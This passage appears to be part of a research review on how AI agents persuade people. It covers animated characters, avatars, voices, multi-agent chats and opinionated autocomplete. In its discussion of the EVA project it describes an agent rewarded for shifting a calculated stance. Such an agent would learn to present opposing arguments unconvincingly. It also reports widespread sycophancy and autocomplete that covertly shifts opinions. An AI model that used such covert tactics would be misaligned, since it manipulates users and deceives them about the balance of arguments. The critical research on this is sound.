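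The title's claim that arguments matter more than appearance fits the satisfaction ratings. It fits the other two outcomes less well, because their interactions mean that the effect of the arguments depended on who delivered them. The result for confidence is also suspiciously large. If the four groups had ten people each, the reported test value implies that consistent coaches scored about 1.9 standard deviations higher on confidence than inconsistent ones. Hardly any 20-minute conversation has such a large effect, so chance or something unusual about the sample probably inflated it.

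### An agent that learns which face convinces

Each version of these characters behaved the same way with everyone who met it. The EVA project in Augsburg and Ulm, a sister project of BEA, aimed to build a character that adjusts its expressions to each listener. Weber and colleagues built this character to argue for an assigned stance on a hotel. It learns by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and repeats those that earn the most reward.

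For each argument, the program records which side the argument favours, whether it supports or attacks the point it answers, and how positive its wording is. It then chooses an emotion, such as happiness, sadness or anger, at low, medium or high strength, which the character shows with its face and gestures. The user presses "convincing", "neutral" or "not convincing", which counts as 1, 0.5 or 0. About one time in twenty, the program picks an expression at random to keep exploring alternatives.

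The reward comes from a calculation over the tree of arguments. The program works out a value for every argument from the bottom of the tree upwards:

value = (user's press + contributions of the arguments below it) ÷ (1 + number of arguments below it)

A supporting argument contributes its own value, and an attacking argument contributes 1 minus its value. Any argument the user has not yet judged counts as 0.5. The value at the top of the tree is the user's calculated stance on the hotel.

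Suppose there is one argument for the hotel and one against. The calculated stance starts at (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) ÷ 3 = 0.5. The user finds the argument in favour convincing, which raises the stance to (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) ÷ 3 = 0.67. She then dismisses the argument against, raising it to (0.5 + 1 + 1) ÷ 3 = 0.83. After each press, a character that favours the hotel receives a reward proportional to the rise. A character whose assigned stance is against the hotel loses reward for the same presses.

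Two things follow. When the rewards of a whole conversation are added up, the intermediate steps cancel out:

total reward = constant × (last calculated stance − first calculated stance)

The program therefore learns to move the calculated stance, and that calculation does not include the user's own opinion. It also receives the same reward when the user rejects an opposing argument as when she accepts a supporting one at the same place in the tree. This gives it an incentive to present opposing arguments with whatever expression makes them least convincing. A user may believe that she has heard both sides without knowing that the program selected a less convincing delivery for one of them.

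Whether this matters depends on how closely the button presses track opinions. Someone who presses "convincing" because the character looks cheerful produces the same reward as someone who has changed her mind. In Parmar and colleagues' counsellor experiment, a program rewarded for users' satisfaction would have chosen the character with library gestures over the still one, and so given up a gain of more than a point in people's intentions.

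Weber and colleagues tested the learning algorithm on 1,000 simulated users, each with fixed preferences about expressions. The program moved their calculated stance steadily towards its own side, even when a quarter of the feedback was random. This confirms that the algorithm can find programmed preferences, but not that real people have such preferences or that satisfying them changes opinions.

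The study with 48 students tested only the link between button presses and a final decision. Each student judged 43 arguments in 10 to 15 minutes and then said whether they would like to visit the hotel. Nobody had asked them this beforehand, so the study could not measure whether their opinions changed. The instructions also told them to mark whether an argument was helpful, not whether it changed their mind.

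When the program was at least 90 per cent confident, it predicted the decision correctly in 87.5 per cent of cases. The published percentages fit only one set of head counts, in which this figure is 7 people out of 8. In the broadest group for which the researchers report accuracy, the program predicted correctly for 19 people out of 30. Tossing a coin for each person would do at least that well about one time in ten. For most of these students, the presses were at best a rough guide to what they decided.

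The program could be rewarded for actual opinion change by asking users the opinion question before and after the conversation, but learning would be slow. It would get one signal per user instead of 43, so it would need many users to learn which expressions work. Weber's later dissertation, *Fostering Critical Reflection* (2024), has a different goal. It uses neural networks to make people aware of how gestures sway them, and a dialogue system to steer users towards arguments from the other side.

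### Two agents, or five

Two characters can also work together to persuade a viewer. Kantharaju and colleagues compared twelve arrangements of their film critics and film fans, with 15 to 18 participants in each. Either one character addressed the viewer, two took turns doing so, or one persuaded the other while the viewer watched. The researchers also varied the characters' gender and whether they looked and talked like middle-aged experts or students. The characters were fully animated, but participants only watched clips of 60 to 90 seconds and could not reply. The paper reports 209 participants, but the groups add up to 205.

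Participants read descriptions of three films and rated how likely they were to watch each, from 1 to 5. They then saw a clip promoting the film they had rated lowest and rated that film again, so the study measured a change in intention to watch. Three questionnaire items after the clip measured perceived persuasiveness. Each participant did this three times, once each for comedy, crime and history.

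| Arrangement | Measured change | Perceived persuasiveness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| One character | 0.285 | 2.882 |
| Two characters address the viewer | 0.413 | 3.028 |
| One character persuades another | 0.604 | 2.969 |

People rated two characters who spoke to them directly as the most persuasive, but they changed their ratings of the films most after watching one character persuade another. The experiment is best known for this reversal, but the evidence for it is weaker than it appears. Kantharaju and colleagues acknowledge that the three arrangements did not differ significantly in measured change, and the two arrangements with a pair of characters scored only 0.06 points apart on the questionnaire.

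The measured changes probably overstate the clip's effect. The clip always promoted the lowest-rated film, so many ratings started at or near 1 and had little room to fall. People's ratings also vary a little from one moment to the next, so the lowest-rated film will tend to score higher the second time even without a clip, an effect called regression to the mean. A group that rated the films twice without watching a clip would have shown how much of the rise this effect explains. The comparison between arrangements is still fair, because the same bias affected all of them.

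Sasaki and Inaba (2025) also used a second listener, this time with language models, in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*. In their study, 480 people in Japan discussed healthy eating by text with agents that had no body or voice. One agent argued for better eating habits. For three quarters of the participants, a second agent, Yuu, joined as a fellow listener and began by raising doubts. In two of these groups Yuu came to agree in the third of five turns, and in the other it never did. Some participants had also chatted with Yuu beforehand about another habit, such as sleep or exercise.

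When people had chatted with Yuu first, their answers moved 0.625 points more on a five-point scale if Yuu was persuaded than if it was not (*p* < .001). This is good evidence that the second agent's behaviour mattered, but most of the gap came from an unpersuaded Yuu weakening the persuader's effect. Compared with the group that heard the persuader alone, an unpersuaded Yuu significantly reduced the change, by 0.358 points. A persuaded Yuu increased the change by about 0.27 points after a chat and reduced it by about 0.16 without one, but neither difference was significant. There is therefore no firm evidence that adding a persuadable companion changes opinions more than using one agent alone.

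The size of the change within any single group is a poor measure of persuasion, because the questions were worded differently before and after the chat. Before it, participants said how often they ate three meals a day or whether they considered nutritional balance. Afterwards, they said how often they would like to eat three meals a day or whether they would like to consider nutritional balance in future. Most people would like to eat better than they do, so the answers would have risen without any conversation. The groups can still be compared with each other, since everyone answered the same pair of questions.

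Chatting with Yuu seems to have helped. When Yuu was persuaded, people who had chatted with it beforehand changed by 0.425 points more than those who had not (*p* < .01). Small talk with Elizabeth had the opposite effect. Elizabeth was about to argue a case, whereas Yuu was supposedly in the same position as the user. Users may see a persuader's friendliness as a tactic, but take more interest in a fellow listener's change of mind if that listener has been friendly. No study here has directly compared the two kinds of agent.

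In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when several agents argue for the same side. They had 94 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents. The agents were barely embodied, each shown as a cartoon picture beside its typed messages. All three groups received the same scripted arguments, and only the number of agents delivering them differed. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 added short replies to what the user wrote. The agents supported the user's side on one topic and opposed it on the other.

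When the agents disagreed with the user, a group of three moved opinions 0.51 points towards their position on a six-point scale, while a single agent with the same arguments moved them 0.16 points away from its position. This difference of 0.67 points is about 0.7 standard deviations. It is likely to be an overestimate, because with about 30 people per group, only differences of at least about half a standard deviation would have been statistically significant. The number of agents affected opinions on video games but not on self-driving cars.

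Five agents did not shift opinions significantly more than one did, even though people felt more pressure to agree with them. Song and colleagues attribute this to reactance, the tendency to resist when persuasion feels like a threat to one's freedom. With groups this small, the result could also be due to chance. Participants' own accounts did not match the measured opinion change, as the share who said that opposing agents had influenced them rose with the number of agents, from 18 to 29 to 37 per cent.

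Participants reported that the agents influenced them socially, but they did not find the information more persuasive when more agents delivered it. One person in the group of five compared the agents to a high school clique, and two in the group of three said they felt left out when the host, another agent that led the discussion, pointed out that the others all agreed. The agents produced this feeling with only cartoon pictures and typed agreement, without a voice or a moving face.

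## Whether a face or a voice adds to the effect of the words

Elizabeth, the exercise counsellor, persuaded people as well in plain text as with a face, but with only 47 participants, the researchers could have missed even a doubling of her effect. Language models now allow much larger comparisons, in which hundreds of people talk freely with an agent instead of choosing replies from a menu. In the fullest of these, a climate trial that Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn published in October 2026, talking characters changed what people picked in a simulated shop and a text chatbot did not. However, the characters also differed from the chatbot in many other ways, so the face may have contributed nothing to the result.

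### Choices, attitudes and intentions

Each of the six groups had 94 to 100 members. The first talked with a beluga whale that described how its home waters were warming. The second talked with a simulated version of the activist Greta Thunberg, and the third with a simulated version of the actor Emma Watson. The fourth talked with an unnamed woman who had no special expertise (the plain avatar). The fifth typed to a chatbot with an equally ordinary persona, and the sixth had no conversation. The conversations lasted at least five minutes and dealt with packaging and everyday shopping. All five agents could draw on the same facts, such as how the footprint of a refill pouch compares with that of a plastic bottle.

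Before and after the conversation, participants chose between two equally priced versions of a fruit, a snack, a shampoo and a soap. The score, from 0 to 4, is the number of products for which they chose the version with less packaging. Six questions on a seven-point scale measured environmental attitudes. The table shows how far each group differed from the group without a conversation, adjusted for starting scores and personal characteristics. An asterisk marks differences that stayed significant after correction for multiple tests.

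| Agent | Low-packaging products picked (0 to 4) | Environmental attitudes (1 to 7) | Products picked two months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beluga whale | +0.49* | +0.36* | +0.66* |
| Greta Thunberg | +0.61* | +0.22 | +0.45 |
| Emma Watson | +0.48* | +0.14 | +0.29 |
| Plain avatar | +0.40* | +0.06 | +0.26 |
| Text chatbot | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The plain avatar changed choices by an average of 0.40 products per person, equivalent to two people in five each switching one more product. The chatbot's effect was 0.002 products (95 per cent confidence interval −0.28 to 0.28). Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn also compared the plain avatar directly with the chatbot and found a difference of 0.40 products (interval 0.10 to 0.67). They had registered the question in advance, but not this particular test. Still, all four characters had larger effects than the chatbot, by similar margins, so chance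 is an unlikely explanation.

Most other outcomes did not change. The researchers asked people what share of a study bonus they would give to a climate cause and how willing they were to share climate information, both of which measure intention. No group differed from the one without a conversation by more than 2.3 percentage points on donations or 0.05 points out of seven on sharing. Support for climate policies, denial of climate change and the sense that it is a distant problem did not differ significantly either. People who had talked with the whale or with Thunberg were more inclined to choose refillable products in the coming week, by 0.67 and 0.54 points out of seven respectively, though only the whale's effect remained significant after a stricter correction. No agent made people plan to eat less meat or drive less.

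The effect of the interface was therefore clearest in the test that most resembled the conversation. The agents had just talked about packaging, and the shop then offered a choice between more packaging and less. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn concede that speaking with a character may have kept people thinking about packaging or made them more eager to give the expected answer. The chatbot covered the same subject without any effect, so this explanation works only if speaking has more of this influence than typing. It may well have, since telling someone aloud that you will buy refills can feel more like a promise.

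Attitudes followed a different pattern. The plain avatar hardly changed them compared with either no conversation or the chatbot (a difference of 0.11 points, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.29). People who talked with the whale scored 0.31 points higher than those who talked with the plain avatar. A face and a voice cannot explain that gap, because both agents had them, but the whale had a different identity and said different things. A program that sorted the agents' lines by persuasive technique found personal testimony, such as the whale's memories of colder water, in 55 per cent of the whale's passages and 10 per cent of the plain avatar's. The agent's identity and what it said therefore seem to have affected opinions more than whether it spoke aloud. The trial did not test this by having a group chat with the whale by typing.

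### Two months later

About two months after the first session, 287 of the 576 participants returned, between 45 and 52 from each group. Only those assigned to the whale still picked significantly more low-packaging products than the group without a conversation. The plain avatar's advantage was 0.26 products, with an interval from −0.24 to 0.76, so the effect may have disappeared or lasted in full. Attitudes no longer differed significantly for any agent.

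Participants had an additional session with their assigned agent between the first five-minute conversation and the follow-up, so the whale's result may not be a lasting effect of the first conversation alone. A software fault left complete records of the additional session for only 13 to 21 people per agent, so it is unclear how many took part. Among the people who later returned, the whale's group had gained 0.84 products immediately after the first conversation, while the groups with the other three characters had gained between 1.04 and 1.15. By the follow-up, the whale's group had risen by another 0.38 and the other three had fallen by 0.14 to 0.22. A single conversation should not have a larger effect after two months than immediately afterward. The additional session may have produced the later rise, or it may have been chance, since the group had only 50 people.

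Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn hypothesise that the whale served as a memorable reminder when people made a choice, and one participant wrote that they now thought about refills with every purchase. However, the difference between the whale and the average of the other characters was not significant (*p* = .056). People who returned were older, more agreeable and more conscientious than those who did not. This limits how far the result applies to others, but it does not bias the comparison between agents, because the people who returned were similar across groups.

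### What changed along with the face

The trial's closest test of embodiment is its comparison of the plain avatar with the chatbot. This comparison combines the effects of a picture, a synthetic voice and spoken input, and the two set-ups also differ in other ways.

The pictures were still images, so the plain avatar's advantage did not come from facial expressions or gestures, the features that theories of embodiment usually emphasise. The two agents also used different words. The researchers gave both the same kind of instructions, but Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the chatbot's replies, while the company ElevenLabs ran the spoken sessions with a language model that the paper does not name. A classifier found questions inviting people to reflect on their habits in 84 per cent of the chatbot's passages and 72 per cent of the plain avatar's, but nobody checked its results against human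 judgement. People also speak faster than they type, so five minutes with an avatar may have contained more conversation than five minutes with the chatbot.

The trial is thus much more useful to a company choosing between this talking avatar and this chatbot than to a psychologist who wants to know whether people respond to a face. The company learns that the avatar will lead more people to pick the product with less packaging, at least a few minutes later. The trial also makes it seem less likely that the face and voice worked by making the agent more credible. If they had, users should have rated the plain avatar as more credible than the chatbot, but both averaged 4.69 out of 7.

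To separate the features, researchers would need several versions of one agent, each with a single change from the version above it:

| Version | Added feature |
|---|---|
| User types, agent replies in writing | None |
| User types, agent replies aloud | Synthetic voice |
| User speaks, agent replies aloud | Spoken input |
| As above, with a still picture | Picture |
| As above, with a mouth that moves in time with the voice | Movement |

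Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn compared written replies with a spoken conversation that included a still picture, so speech and the picture were introduced together. In the 2023 experiment with BEA, all participants typed, so spoken input was not a factor, but the agent's voice, face and gestures were still introduced together.

### Adding an avatar to an unchanged voice

A tool for the lower rows of that table now exists. In *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI*, Hamada and Gu (2026) describe Deskmate, a program that puts an avatar in front of a commercial voice service without altering the service. It works in four steps:

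1. The participant opens a voice service such as ChatGPT in a browser and shares the sound of that tab with Deskmate.
2. Deskmate measures features of the sound, such as its loudness and sudden rises in volume. It does not transcribe the words or use the participant's microphone.
3. From these features it calculates seven values, including how far the mouth should open and which expression the face should have.
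4. Depending on the group to which the server has assigned the participant, the screen shows no avatar, a still one, or one whose mouth moves with the voice.

Every group hears replies from the same service in the same voice, so any difference between groups must come from the avatar. Comparing no avatar with a still one tests the effect of the picture, and comparing a still one with a moving one tests the effect of movement. Deskmate also hides the avatar while participants fill in the questionnaires before and after the conversation. Everyone therefore answers on the same screen, without a character who seems to be waiting for their answers, which removes one reason to answer politely.

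The words can still differ between groups, because a participant who sees a friendly face may talk more openly and so receive different replies. Hamada and Gu point out that the experiment therefore estimates a total effect, which includes every change in the conversation that the avatar causes. Comparing only conversations that participants found equally interesting would undermine the random assignment, because the avatar may have influenced how interesting the conversations were. Researchers could isolate the direct effect of the face by playing the same recording to everyone, but participants would then no longer be having a conversation.

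Deskmate is a limited test of embodiment. It bases the avatar's expressions on the rhythm of the voice rather than the meaning of the words, so the face could look surprised just because the voice got louder. Like BEA's neutral gestures, such a face might make the agent livelier without supporting any particular argument. Participants also use their own accounts with the voice service, which have different settings and memories of past conversations, and the provider may change the service during a study. Random assignment spreads these differences across the groups but does not remove the noise they create.

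Nobody has yet reported a user study with Deskmate, and a useful one would have to be large. Suppose that the picture accounts for half of the plain avatar's advantage over the chatbot, or 0.2 products. The published confidence interval implies that the adjusted scores had a standard deviation of about 0.9, which makes 0.2 products about 0.22 SD. The formula from the discussion of BEA then gives

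people per group = 2 × (2.8 ÷ 0.22)² ≈ 320

The 2026 trial had about 95.

### Spoken agents without a face

Several large experiments have tested whether an agent that speaks but has no visible character can change opinions. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 people in the United Kingdom to rate feminism on a scale from 0 (has not gone far enough) to 10 (has gone too far). Three groups then talked aloud with OpenAI's model GPT-4o for about ten minutes. The researchers told the model to maintain that feminism has not gone far enough in one group, to maintain that it has gone too far in another, and simply to discuss the topic in the third. They never told it to persuade anyone. The control group recorded a short statement of their own views and heard no reply.

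| Model's instructions | Shift compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Maintain "not far enough" | −0.96 |
| No position | −0.37 |
| Maintain "too far" | +0.38 |

All three shifts were statistically significant. In the control group, the rank order of opinions barely changed (a correlation of .94 between before and after), so most of the movement in the other groups was probably due to the conversations. Some of that movement could be a demand effect, because an agent that defends one position for ten minutes makes the purpose of the study fairly easy to guess. Frantzi and colleagues also asked about social media and climate change, but did so to make people less likely to anchor on their first answer about feminism.

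The voice came from the same speech system in every group, yet arguments for one side moved people more than twice as far as arguments for the other. What the agent said therefore made a large difference with the interface held constant. This may be because the model argued the two sides differently in the transcripts. When it argued that feminism has not gone far enough, it offered new evidence in 98 per cent of conversations and usually addressed the reasons that opponents gave. When it argued the opposite, it changed the subject more often and addressed opponents' reasons in only a quarter of cases. The model may have been biased towards the first position, or good arguments for the second may be harder to find.

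The agent with no assigned position still moved its users towards the view that feminism has not gone far enough, so an agent without an assigned side is not necessarily neutral. A two-sided agent that generates its own arguments therefore needs a check on what it says. BEA's designers avoided that need by using a fixed store of arguments.

The researchers also examined sycophancy, meaning that the agent flatters users or avoids challenging them. Another language model, whose judgements agreed well with those of human coders, found it in about nine conversations out of ten. Users rated sycophantic conversations as more persuasive and more pleasant, but their opinions did not change more. The finding about opinions is imprecise because only about 40 of the 452 conversations were free of sycophancy. Its confidence interval includes an effect of half a point in either direction, which is more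 than the effect of the agent without a position. The researchers also did not assign sycophancy at random, so users who were already agreeable may have both prompted it and given higher ratings.

The phone experiment in *The Sound of Persuasion*, since published in *PNAS*, compared voices with one another. Dolan (2026) explains in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive* that the team from Brigham Young University and Purdue University recruited about 4,300 American participants in May and June 2025. Participants answered three questions on defence spending and three on aid to the poor, which the researchers combined into one opinion score per issue. Half then discussed defence with the agent and half discussed aid. The calls lasted two to three minutes and used 14 synthetic voices with different accents, according to a Russian news report,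 Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026). GPT-4o asked for the person's position and then argued for the opposite one.

On average, opinions moved towards the agent's side. Век gives no figure for this shift and mentions no control group that received no call. The agent always argued against the participant's own view, so without such a group, regression to the mean, from firmer answers to milder ones, would look like persuasion. This bias affected the male-voice and female-voice groups equally, so it does not distort the comparison between them.

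That comparison found no overall difference. People changed their opinions more on defence than on aid to the poor, and women changed theirs more than men. The researchers could not assign listeners' gender, so they cannot say that it caused the difference. According to Век, the penalty for female voices that argued against stereotype comes from an exploratory subgroup analysis, so it calls for more caution than the abstract suggests. Jia, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Voice Assortment Problem*, likewise argue that firms should match voices to social situations instead of seeking a single best voice.

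OpenAI ran a different comparison for its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a safety report on the model. More than 3,800 people in the United States heard a recording of, or talked with, either a human or the model's synthetic voice. The AI recordings shifted political opinions 78 per cent as much as the human ones, and the AI conversations 65 per cent as much. A week later, the remaining effects were 0.8 per cent for AI conversations and −0.72 per cent for AI recordings, so little seems to have lasted. The AI may have been less persuasive because people resisted the synthetic voice or because the model argued less well than the humans. The test cannot separate these explanations, because both the voice and the words differed. OpenAI also tested written persuasion, but against articles by professional writers, so the written and spoken results cannot be compared directly.

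### Direct comparisons of text, voice and avatar

These three projects involved about 8,700 people, and none gave a comparable group the same conversation in writing. They show that spoken agents can shift opinions, at least for a short time, but not whether the same words would have been as persuasive in writing.

Virtual reality gives an agent a much stronger physical presence than a picture on a screen does, because the user wears a headset and seems to share a room with the agent. Lim, Schmälzle and Bente (2024), in *Artificial social influence via human-embodied AI agent interaction in immersive virtual reality*, had 60 people (average age 23) talk about health with a coach based on GPT-4. For 19 of them the coach was a virtual character of their own gender, for 21 it was a character of the other gender, and 20 used a text chat. The characters moved their lips and eyes. The researchers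 measured behaviour by recording which snack people chose afterwards.

Users of virtual reality felt more strongly that they were with someone else than users of text did. Lim and colleagues had expected people to take healthy snacks more often when the coach was of their own gender, in line with the experiment by Guadagno and colleagues on attitudes. The difference went the other way and was not significant. People, especially men, also tended to look longer at a coach of the other gender. The groups were so small that the experiment could reliably have detected an effect on snacks only if, for example, half of one group and nearly nine in ten of the other had taken a healthy snack.

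Lim and colleagues conclude that embodiment is crucial to AI's influence on behaviour, but their evidence for embodiment concerns the feeling of presence, and their hypothesis about snacks concerned the match in gender. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn's more cautious reading is that embodiment increased presence without reliably changing what people chose.

Hamada and Gu also cite an experiment they both worked on, which comes closer to the comparison this field needs. Albrecht and colleagues tested text, voice and avatar versions of Future You, a program in which people talk with a simulated older version of themselves, and all three had similar main effects. The aim was to make people feel more connected to their future selves, which is neither an opinion on a disputed question nor a behaviour. Hamada and Gu mention a four-week randomised trial with a similar result, in which text and two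 kinds of voice did not differ significantly in their effects on loneliness or on how much people socialised.

These findings do not contradict the climate trial, because the outcomes are so different, but they make it risky to treat that trial's 0.40 products as the general effect of a face and a voice. The same research group found a clear advantage for one talking agent and none for another. In the climate trial, the plain avatar had a clear advantage over text for packaging but not for attitudes.

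## Text tools that suggest arguments during discussion and writing

Most software that suggests arguments has neither a face nor a voice. Even BEA used a text window when its researchers tested its suggestions, and users accepted about three quarters of them. Text tools usually help with a task, such as writing a post or preparing for a debate, and researchers can use them to study the effects of suggesting arguments without an embodied agent. None of the tools below forced users to adopt an argument, but they differ in who chose the side to argue and whether anyone measured users' opinions.

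| Tool | Who chose the side | What users had to do with the argument | Was opinion measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot that adds missing arguments to a group chat | Chance | Nothing | Beforehand, but no change reported |
| Chatbot for preparing a discussion | The researchers, relative to the user's view | Reply to it | Before and after |
| Debate page with a summary | Nobody: it showed both sides | Nothing | Before and after, as a side result |
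| Biased autocomplete | The researchers | Nothing, but one key inserted it | After, and in one experiment also before |
| General chatbot as a discussion partner | Nobody: the model had no assigned side | Reply to it | Before and after |

### Missing arguments in a group chat

Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, tested ArgumentBot, a program that brings up points a group has overlooked. They first asked 66 experts about the use of AI in healthcare and compiled a list of arguments from the answers. People in the United Kingdom then discussed the topic for ten minutes in text chats of four or five people. After two, five and eight minutes, a language model compared the conversation with the list and randomly picked an argument nobody had raised. ArgumentBot posted it as a question beginning "Have you considered", with a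 sentence of explanation.

The researchers ran two experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 participants, and preregistered their hypotheses. In both, people whose chat included the bot raised more distinct arguments, by 0.24 SD in the first experiment and 0.11 SD in the second. In the first experiment, groups averaged 14.7 arguments without the bot and 16.2 with it. In the second, they averaged 15.4 without it and between 16.2 and 17.4 with it, depending on its label. The bot worked best when labelled "Alex (Moderator)". When it appeared as an ordinary participant called Alex, it raised individuals' counts in the first experiment but not in the second. Labelling it as an AI made no significant difference.

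The researchers' counting method favours the bot because they counted only arguments from the list it used for its suggestions. They excluded the bot's own messages, but a participant's reply to one could still add to the count. ArgumentBot made three suggestions per discussion and the group totals rose by between 0.8 and 2 arguments, so replies to the suggestions could account for the whole increase. Some suggestions did lead participants to raise other points. In one chat, after the bot mentioned that AI can spot rare symptoms, a participant agreed and added that AI could replace nurses in detecting problems, and another then asked about unemployment among nurses.

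Participants noticed the new arguments, but they did not rate the discussion as more open to a wide range of viewpoints. The effects on this rating ranged from −0.02 to 0.05 SD, and none was significant. Judging from the published *p* values, each experiment could reliably have detected an effect of about 0.17 SD, so the null result is not due to having too few participants. In the second experiment, the bot made people feel that opportunities to contribute were less equal. Vuk and colleagues suggest that ten minutes was short and that the bot's points did not always fit the conversation.

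The researchers asked for participants' stance on AI in healthcare before the discussion but report no change in it. The average stance would probably have moved little anyway, because the bot would mostly raise risks with groups that had mentioned only benefits, and vice versa, so shifts in different groups could cancel out. A better test would be whether people moved towards the side their group had neglected.

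### Preparing for a discussion with a chatbot

*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did measure opinions, but with only 83 students and one topic, whether economic growth helps protect the environment. Each student first talked for five to ten rounds with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5. The chatbot always disagreed with the student, always agreed, or gave one argument on each side. The students then discussed the topic by text with another person, who was in fact a member of the research team. This person used a script to disagree with every student and gradually worked towards a consensus.

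| Chatbot | People | Changed position | Trust in the chatbot (out of 7) | Later turns that expressed agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing | 27 | 16 (59%) | 4.56 | 31% |
| Balanced | 29 | 9 (31%) | 5.49 | 39% |
| Agreeing | 27 | 9 (33%) | 5.17 | 49% |

People trusted the opposing chatbot least but changed their position most often after talking with it. Across the three groups, the result for trust is solid (*p* < .001), but the one for opinions is borderline (*p* ≈ .06). People changed their position significantly more often with the opposing chatbot than with the balanced one (*p* ≈ .03), but not than with the agreeing one (*p* ≈ .06, calculated from the head counts). The paper's summary table marks the difference between the opposing and agreeing chatbots as significant, but its text does not.

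A third of the students whose chatbot only agreed with them still changed position. Song and colleagues sorted answers into support, opposition and no clear stance, and counted any move between these as a change. Many students may have had unstable opinions on a question they had rarely considered. Every student talked with a chatbot, so the agreeing group is the closest to a control group. Among students who talked with the opposing chatbot, 59 per cent changed position. Using the agreeing group as the baseline, the chatbot's opposition changed the position of about a quarter of them.

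The opposing chatbot was instructed to oppose the user, so it switched sides when a user came to agree with it, unlike an agent that argues for a single position. Two students noticed this and found it unreliable.

Students who had talked with the agreeing chatbot were more agreeable towards the person they met next. The evidence is weaker than the reported *p* of .008 suggests, because the test treated 502 turns by 83 people as if each came from a different person.

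### Remembering an argument and accepting it

In *Towards Healthy Engagement with Online Debates*, Rieger, Shaheen and colleagues (2022) tested whether a tool could help people remember arguments they disagreed with. The 212 participants had strong views on school uniforms, capital punishment or choosing a baby's sex. Each read a debate page with 18 short contributions, which together made three arguments for a proposal and three against it.

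About a quarter of the participants saw only the contributions. The others also saw a summary of both sides, below a line of text that encouraged them to read it but contained no arguments itself. One group saw a neutral line. For a second group, the line used the persuasion technique each person was most susceptible to, according to a questionnaire covering six techniques, such as appeals to consensus or to returning a favour. For the last group, the technique was chosen at random.

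Neither the summary nor the personalised suggestion had a detectable effect on how well participants recalled opposing arguments (*p* = .59 for the difference among the four groups). The researchers had registered this test in advance, but their measure of recall was poor. Participants saw ten arguments and said whether each had appeared on the page. They were right about 82.5 per cent of the arguments that had appeared and 42.6 per cent of those that had not, which suggests that they tended to say yes. They averaged 64 per cent on the opposing arguments, compared with the 60 per cent they would have scored by always saying yes.

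Initial attitudes weakened by an average of 0.6 points on a seven-point scale without a summary and by 0.9 to 1.1 points with one. Some of this is probably regression to the mean, since the study admitted only people with strong views, but that should have affected all the groups equally. Rieger and colleagues did not register this comparison and present it only as an idea for further research. If the difference holds up, the summaries changed opinions without improving recall.

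A reader may remember an argument well because she spent several minutes refuting it, or let an argument change her mind and forget it a week later. Recall requires her to notice and store the argument, whereas a change of opinion requires her to accept it and give it more weight than her existing reasons. The tool ArguMentor displays counterarguments beside newspaper opinion pieces. Pitre and Luther (2024) found that it helped 24 readers produce more claims and counterarguments and remember the claims better. We cannot infer persuasion from these results, because the readers may have understood the debate better and still kept their original opinions.

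### Autocomplete with an opinion

Stronger evidence that suggestions change opinions comes from writing assistants. In an early experiment, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without help. The others had an assistant based on the language model GPT-3, which suggested a continuation whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made it suggest arguments for social media in one group and against it in the other. Writers could accept a suggestion word by word with the tab key, request a new one or carry on typing.

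Writers whose assistant favoured or criticised social media argued for the same position about twice as often as the control group did. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35 per cent of the control group. The favourable assistant shifted opinions by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19.

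The effect on the posts was about 0.5 SD, more than twice as large. Some people evidently accepted sentences that they did not fully believe, and the assistant most influenced the posts of those who finished fastest. A later experiment also shows why researchers should not infer opinions from assisted text. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 adults in the United Kingdom received paragraphs that an AI had written from their ratings, notes or drafts. They were told to edit each paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but they changed only 23 per cent of the paragraphs, mostly in small ways. Many paragraphs may have needed no changes, but participants probably accepted others because they were good enough.

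Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for opinions before the task, because people who have just stated a view may feel committed to it. The comparison afterwards is still sound because participants were randomly assigned, with about 500 in each group. At the end, the researchers asked participants what they had believed beforehand, but these recollections also leaned towards the assistant's side, by 0.14 SD. A demand effect seems unlikely to explain much, since only about 14 per cent mentioned an effect on opinions when asked what the study was about.

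Several of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University, published two further experiments in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. One group wrote alone, another received suggestions of about 24 words in favour of testing, and a third read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without autocomplete. Compared with writing alone, the suggestions moved opinions nearly half a point on a five-point scale, more than the list did.

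The second experiment had 1,097 participants and covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment. This time the researchers had asked participants for their opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how far each person moved. People with the assistant shifted towards its side, while the control group did not.

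Warning participants that the assistant was biased, either before they wrote or straight afterwards, did not reduce the shift in their opinions. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* that "nothing helped". If the participants were split evenly between a control group, an unwarned group and two warned groups, the experiment could reliably have detected a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation between two groups, or a somewhat smaller one after adjusting for earlier opinions. It would probably have detected the effect of a warning that removed the whole shift, but might have missed that of a warning that reduced it slightly.

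Awareness of bias may matter more in a conversation than with autocomplete, because people can treat a chatbot they argue with as an opponent but may regard a sentence finished by autocomplete as their own. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that a model persuades less when people perceive it as politically biased.

### Do writers persuade themselves?

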